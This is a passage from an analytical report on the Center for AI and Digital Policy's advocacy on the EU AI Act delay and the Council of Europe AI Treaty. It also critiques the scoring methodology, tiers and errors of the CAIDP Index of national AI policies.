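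CAIDP did not sign the EDRi letter and was not among the 127 organisations behind Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, which opposed the Commission's plan to reopen the EU's digital laws. Its position has to be inferred from the 2025 recommendations in its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which call for frameworks such as the EU AI Act to be implemented and enforced. Those recommendations are hard to reconcile with postponement, but CAIDP is not known to have campaigned against it.

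The companies got much of what they wanted. The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the governments agreed on it on 7 May 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a release carried by the EU's diplomatic service. The postponed duties include the impact assessments that CAIDP and others had sought.

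The earlier bans remain, and the Omnibus added one on AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. But ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, had opposed the delay from the start. Its *AI Omnibus* calls the process a blow to democratic lawmaking because the EU changed the substance of a law without a proper impact assessment or public consultation.

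### Inside and outside the treaty negotiations

CAIDP had a more direct role in the AI Treaty, at least at first. The Council of Europe set up a preparatory committee in 2019 to study what a treaty on AI might contain. Rotenberg, Hickok and their colleague Karine Caunes recalled in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that civil society groups attended all of the committee's meetings as observers for two years, made suggestions and worked with national delegations. CAIDP sent the committee a statement on legal standards in November 2021, and the committee agreed unanimously on the elements of a treaty soon afterwards.

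A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence began negotiating the treaty itself in April 2022. It brought together the 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. In January 2023 the committee moved the drafting into a smaller group that excluded civil society. CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials protested on 17 January.

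Rotenberg, Hickok and Caunes wrote that states outside the Council of Europe had urged the change. They also blamed the European Commission, which had told its delegates to slow the talks until the EU AI Act was finished. They argued that many delegates now came from economic ministries and lacked expertise in human rights. Civil society groups kept their observer seats in the full committee, so they could still comment on drafts (Global Partners Digital, 2024), but they were absent when states negotiated the wording.

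The treaty's treatment of national security was already in dispute in September 2023, when civil society groups proposed two alternatives, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The treaty could either not mention national security at all, or mention it only as a ground for restricting rights when the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Unlike a general exemption, either option would have made governments justify each restriction.

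By January 2024 the bigger dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and Japan lobbied for a treaty that covered only public bodies, according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*. The EU countered with a text that did not exempt companies by default, but CADE lists Germany, France and five other EU members as supporting a limited scope in the hope of wider acceptance. CAIDP and many other groups signed ARTICLE 19's open letter, *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs*, which asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

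### What Article 3 requires

The negotiators settled these disputes in Article 3, which defines the treaty's scope:

- **Public bodies:** a state must apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf.
- **Other private companies:** a state must address the risks from their AI activities, but it can choose how. It files a declaration that it will either apply the treaty's obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures".
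- **National security:** a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Defence:** the treaty does not apply.
- **Research and development:** the treaty does not apply before a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

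If a government has chosen direct application, the treaty's provisions on matters such as transparency, non-discrimination and remedies extend to private companies such as a bank that uses AI to refuse loans. A government that has chosen other measures must still address the risks, but has far more freedom to decide what is enough. Based on early reports, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* described the compromise as permission to "pick and choose".

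In *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, the slides for a talk in Toronto, Rotenberg (2026) states that NGOs "successfully fought to keep private sector AI systems within the scope" of the treaty. That is true only in a limited sense. Article 3 covers private companies, and no state can ignore the risks these companies create, but NGOs had asked for equal coverage and did not get it. According to a statement from CAIDP Europe, CAIDP itself was "disappointed" that the text the committee finished in 2024 "did not fully reach the AI systems that have the greatest impact", meaning those in the private sector. CAIDP also objected to the exemptions for national security and defence.

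The claim also leaves out the EU, which took part in the negotiations and had its own reason to resist an exemption, because it wanted the treaty to match the EU AI Act. NGOs may have strengthened its resolve, but it's unclear from the public record how much. CAIDP's influence is even harder to separate from that of the other groups that signed the same letters.

Other critics share CAIDP's earlier disappointment. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for national security and most private sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. Article 3 does not exempt companies outright, but Hoxtell may prove right about the effect if many states choose vague measures of their own. Mina Narayanan,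 an analyst at Georgetown University, called the treaty "light on details" in GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*.

CAIDP tried to improve the text and then supported it anyway. The Assembly proposed narrowing the national security exemption and called on member states to recognise, when they ratified the treaty, that it fully applied to private companies. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, Caunes, as executive director of CAIDP Europe, urged ministers to adopt the Assembly's recommendations. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 but kept both the national security exemption and states' choice over how to apply the treaty to private companies.

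### Ratification and the United States

The AI Treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Signing signals an intention to join, but a state is bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, according to LexBlog. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

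The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. This counts towards the five ratifications the treaty needs to take effect, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. The treaty was still not in force on 2 June 2026, when Bergamini (2026), in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, presented a draft resolution urging states to ratify it so that it could take effect rapidly. The resolution would also have states consider regulating AI for national security and defence, which the treaty largely does not cover.

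Rotenberg's slides of May 2026 give 45 countries that had "signed or ratified" the treaty. He includes "EU member states" in the 45, so the figure seems to count the EU's 27 members individually, although the EU signed once on behalf of the bloc. The number of separate signatures is therefore much smaller, and the figure does not show how many have ratified. The EU and nine states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Uruguay are among those that joined later. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the official list of signatures and ratifications.

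The best argument for the compromise is that all five governments that had lobbied to leave companies out have signed. The United States signed under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify under Trump. Rotenberg still counts the country as a signatory, but he lists the Trump administration's disengagement from the treaty as part of a wider American retreat from international AI policy. The negotiators weakened the rules on companies partly to keep American support, and the United States may still not ratify.

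CAIDP now campaigns for governments to sign and ratify the treaty. It has written to governments, collected endorsements, and given countries credit in the CAIDP Index for endorsing the treaty. CAIDP's *Endorse the AI Treaty!* quotes supporters including CAIDP board member Stuart Russell and Almudena Arpón de Mendívil Aldama, president of the International Bar Association. In May 2025, Rotenberg published a piece on the treaty in the law journal *International Legal Materials*. CAIDP announced Uruguay's signature that September, but no government is known to have attributed its decision to the campaign.

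In its pledge, the campaign asks countries to "sign and ratify the Treaty as soon as possible". It does not ask them to apply the treaty directly to private companies, though Article 3 lets each government make that choice and change its declaration later. A country could meet the pledge's terms and still leave its companies under looser rules than CAIDP wanted in 2024.

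## How the index rates countries, and what the ratings show

CAIDP lobbies governments and also grades them in the CAIDP Index, which reports on each country's AI policies, scores the country out of 12 and places it in one of five tiers. CAIDP published the first edition in December 2020 and the sixth in 2026.

Rotenberg modelled the index on *Privacy and Human Rights*, an earlier survey of privacy laws around the world. In his preface to the first edition, he recalled that the survey began as a couple of dozen hand-stapled pages. By 2006 it had passed 1,100 pages, and the printer could no longer bind it in one volume. The survey originally left readers to judge each country for themselves and only later included ratings, whereas CAIDP rated countries from the start.

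### From country reports to tiers

Researchers, now mostly participants in CAIDP's policy clinic, write the country reports from public documents. For the first edition, they searched online for laws, strategies, news and reports by campaign groups. They preferred English versions and sometimes relied on machine translation. The team discussed each draft at weekly meetings, and about 25 outside reviewers commented.

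CAIDP answers the same 12 questions for every country. A "yes" earns one point, a "partly" half a point, and a "no" or "unclear" nothing. All the questions have equal weight. According to its interactive map, CAIDP still used 12 metrics and the main answers "yes," "partly" and "no" in the edition published in 2024.

The tiers have no fixed boundaries. CAIDP groups the totals so that Tier III contains the middle of the distribution, so a country can change tier because other countries improved or declined. In the first edition, Germany was alone in Tier I with 10.5 points, the highest total possible because CAIDP gave no country more than half a point on three of the questions. Tier II ran from 8.5 to 9.5, Tier III from 6 to 7.5, Tier IV from 5 to 5.5 and Tier V from 2.5 to 3.5.

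### The United States and Canada, question by question

The first edition prints every answer, so the arithmetic is easy to follow. These are CAIDP's scores for the two countries in December 2020:

| Question | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has it endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Is it implementing them? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | 1 | 1 |
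| 4. Is it implementing the Declaration? | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Can the public participate meaningfully in national AI policy? | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6. Are AI policy documents readily available? | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7. Is there an independent body or mechanism for AI oversight? | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8. Does national AI policy include goals such as fairness, accountability and the rule of law? | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Does the law give people a right to algorithmic transparency? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
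| 10. Has it supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11. Has it supported the Social Contract for the Age of AI? | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12. Has its data protection agency sponsored two international resolutions on AI? | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7.5 (Tier III)** | **9.5 (Tier II)** |

Algorithmic transparency here means that people can see the logic, factors and data behind an automated decision about them. The resolutions in question 12 came from the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of privacy regulators, in 2018 and 2020.

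That last question accounts for half of Canada's two-point lead. Canada also gained half a point each on public participation, oversight and the Social Contract, and lost half a point on access to documents. The Social Contract is an aspirational statement from the Boston Global Forum, a partner of the institute that then housed CAIDP. Governments could not formally endorse the Social Contract or the Universal Guidelines, so CAIDP gave half points to countries whose policies resembled them. Countries could therefore earn points on two of the 12 questions for agreeing with texts that CAIDP's leaders or their partners had helped to write.

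In its report on the United States, CAIDP criticised opaque policymaking, the lack of a privacy agency, and the FTC's failure to act on several complaints about commercial AI. It also said that the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, had resisted public participation, citing a lawsuit by EPIC, Rotenberg's former organisation. Rotenberg was thus partly grading the government on its response to EPIC, although a federal court had agreed that the commission broke open-government laws.

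### Six editions and a changing group of leaders

The index has grown quickly, and only Canada has been among the leaders in every edition since the second:

| Published | Countries | Contributors | Countries named at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 30 | More than 20 | Germany |
| February 2022 | 50 | More than 100 | Canada, Germany, Italy, Korea |
| April 2023 | 75 | About 200 | Canada, Colombia, Japan, Korea |
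| April 2024 | 80 | More than 500 | Canada, Colombia, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, Slovenia |
| April 2025 | 80 | More than 1,000 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| 2026 | 90 | 1,483 | Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom |

The 2026 edition fills 1,739 pages in three volumes and has 8,546 footnotes.

Some of the movement reflects changes in the rules. In the first edition, CAIDP judged that no country was fully implementing the OECD AI Principles. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea full marks on that question, on the grounds that they had been central to developing and implementing the Principles. Helping to write principles is poor evidence of following them, and half a point can matter a great deal when countries' scores are so close. Three of these countries were among the four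 leaders that year. Germany, the sole leader in 2020, was not, and by 2026 it was in Tier II.

CAIDP also added a question on implementing UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and by 2026 countries could earn credit for endorsing the AI Treaty, according to Rotenberg's slides from May of that year.

Between 2025 and 2026, Korea left the top group, and Norway and Switzerland joined it. Rotenberg cites Norway's leadership on data protection and Nordic cooperation, and Switzerland's multilateral diplomacy and Geneva's role in AI governance. He gives no reason for Korea's fall, which is odd because Korea had just passed a general AI law. April Yoder, who edited the 2025 index, and Randolph described that law in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (2025) as setting duties for AI in high-impact sectors such as healthcare, but without the EU AI Act's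 prohibitions.

The treaty may be part of the explanation. Rotenberg lists it among the strengths of five of the six leaders in 2026, and the EU's signature covers the Netherlands. He does not name Korea as a signatory, though his list is incomplete. If Korea had not signed, it could have lost ground on that question even while strengthening its domestic law.

### Did the United States fall?

Rotenberg's slides describe a "significant downgrade" of the United States to Tier III in 2026. He attributes this to the Trump administration revoking President Biden's executive order on AI, leaving 66 international organisations, and ending AI safety research programmes at federal agencies. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, also placed the country in the middle of the rankings, but suggested that state laws may have helped keep it there.

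These accounts are compatible, since federal policy could have pulled the score down while state laws stopped it from falling further. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same split, with the federal government deregulating and state legislatures passing a record number of AI bills.

The reason for counting state laws is less clear, since CAIDP set out to rate national governments. But California's new privacy law had probably already contributed to the US score in the first edition. CAIDP gave the United States half a point for algorithmic transparency, although the country had no general federal right to it, and the country report discussed the California law under the same heading.

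The United States also started in Tier III. In November 2021, Rotenberg attributed that first rating to the country's opaque policy process and lack of a privacy law. The headline of CAIDP's next edition, in February 2022, was that the country had made progress. It must have reached a higher tier before falling back to Tier III in 2026, so the downgrade undid an earlier improvement and left the country no lower than it had been at the end of Trump's first term. The comparison is rough because CAIDP had since changed some of the questions and tripled the number of countries.

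Some of the American retreat would not affect the score. The United States keeps its credit for endorsing the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration whatever it does afterwards, and the same may be true of its signature on the AI Treaty. The human rights question is also slow to reflect a decline, because since the 2023 edition CAIDP has based the answer on whether Freedom House, a democracy watchdog, classes a country as "Free", "Partly Free" or "Not Free". International IDEA, an intergovernmental body in Stockholm, reported in its *Global Democracy Report* (2026) that the United States had hit 50-year lows. A decline like that does not lower a country's score in the CAIDP Index until Freedom House moves the country into a lower category.

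### What a high score measures

CAIDP defends its ratings as based on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments", which it documents from laws and other official sources. This is an advantage for some questions, because anyone can check whether a country has signed a treaty, and a government cannot easily dismiss the answer as an activist's opinion. But the most easily verified acts are often the least demanding. Rotenberg conceded in his first preface that endorsement is easy to measure and "implementation, not so much".

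China, for example, scored five points in 2020, three of them for endorsing the Principles (through the G20), endorsing the Universal Declaration, and naming the right goals in its national policy.

Saudi Arabia's rating is harder to defend. It scored 6, which put it in Tier III, while Taiwan scored 5.5 and was placed in Tier IV with China, even though CAIDP gave Taiwan full marks for implementing human rights and Saudi Arabia only half. Saudi Arabia received a point for endorsing the Principles because it belongs to the G20, while Taiwan, which belongs to neither the G20 nor the OECD, received none. Without that question, Taiwan would have finished half a point ahead. CAIDP's later use of Freedom House's categories should reduce this problem, since an unfree country can no longer get the same partial credit as a partly free one, but it does not help a place that cannot join either group.

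A serious failure can appear in a country's report and have little effect on its score, as happened with the United Kingdom. In 2020 the government used an algorithm to estimate exam results after the pandemic cancelled the exams. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of students' grades, and ministers withdrew it after protests and a legal challenge. CAIDP's researchers described both this and the London police's live facial recognition at length, but none of the 12 questions covers what a government has done to people with AI. The United Kingdom scored 8.5, one point more than the United States.

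Canada has the same advantage today. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed to pass Parliament, as Yoder and Randolph acknowledge, but the country stayed in the top group. The first edition has no question about whether a country has a general AI law, so Canada would not have lost a point directly when the bill failed. Rotenberg lists the bill on one slide as a strength that is still "in progress", but on another he concedes that it failed and attributes the rating to Canada's "existing strengths".

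Canada's strengths include rules for automated decisions by federal agencies and a privacy commissioner who has investigated both OpenAI and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Its record on public participation is more doubtful. In autumn 2025 the government allowed 30 days for comments on a new AI strategy, and more than 40 civil society organisations rejected the process. Rotenberg says that countries that exclude civil society cannot achieve Tier I status. Canada did hold a consultation, so it may not have broken that rule, but whether a rushed consultation is "meaningful" is a matter of judgement that can change the country's score by up to a full point.

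### Checking the scorers

Several other answers depend on judgement. In its first methodology chapter, CAIDP explains that the choice between "yes" and "partly" depended on the quality of the opportunity for public participation, and on the quality and breadth of oversight bodies. Two careful researchers could easily disagree on these answers, and half a point was enough to separate the bottom of Tier III from the top of Tier IV.

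The usual safeguard is to have two people score each country separately and publish how often they agreed. The first edition's methodology instead describes group discussion and outside review, with no measure of agreement. Discussion can catch mistakes, but it can also hide disagreement if the group settles on one answer. For the 2023 edition, CAIDP revised earlier scores and made what it called additional efforts to "normalize" them across countries. Separate scoring would be more useful now that the index has 1,483 contributors, but it would also be a lot more work.

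The first edition also contained plain errors. Russia's printed answers add up to 6 points, but CAIDP gave its total as 5 and put it in Tier IV. The correct total would have placed Russia in Tier III, beside Israel and Singapore. Italy's answers add up to 9.5, but CAIDP printed 9. Poland and Turkey each have one total in the grid of answers and another in the ranking. Volunteers had produced the volume in a few months, and CAIDP invited corrections. Readers could find the mistakes because CAIDP had published the individual answers.

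### A different kind of index

*AGILE Index 2025* (2025) rates 40 countries on AI governance and sorts them into three tiers. Like CAIDP's index, it draws on policy documents and governance practices, but it also includes research output and exposure to risk. CAIDP deliberately leaves out patents, publications and investment, which it regards as measures of the AI economy. A large research sector can therefore raise a country's rating in the AGILE Index but not in CAIDP's. The AGILE Index is better suited to comparing countries' capacity to govern AI. CAIDP's is more useful for checking whether a government has made particular democratic commitments, provided the reader looks at the individual answers and the country report as well as the tier.

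The OECD now has its own index, which it says measures national AI capabilities and tracks progress on the OECD's AI recommendation. This could help CAIDP answer its second question. In 2020, CAIDP found the OECD's reporting on implementation mostly anecdotal and inconclusive.

### Who uses the ratings

Alain Berset, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, called the index a "trusted global reference", and Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO called the 2024 edition an essential tool. Some of the others who praised the index had worked on it. CAIDP's endorsements page quotes Wonki Min, a member of the 2020 research team. The World Privacy Forum, whose head, Pam Dixon, was on the same team, published *WPF commends CAIDP’s AI and Democratic Values Index*.

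There is less evidence that people use the index. The Utah Legislature's papers include the executive summary of the 2023 edition, which shows that the index reached a legislature but not that any lawmaker relied on it. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists the 2022 edition in its online library, in an entry that reproduces CAIDP's press release. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, a proposal for measuring AI's effects on democracy, cites the index as related work but takes a different approach. None of these examples involves a government changing a policy to improve its rating.
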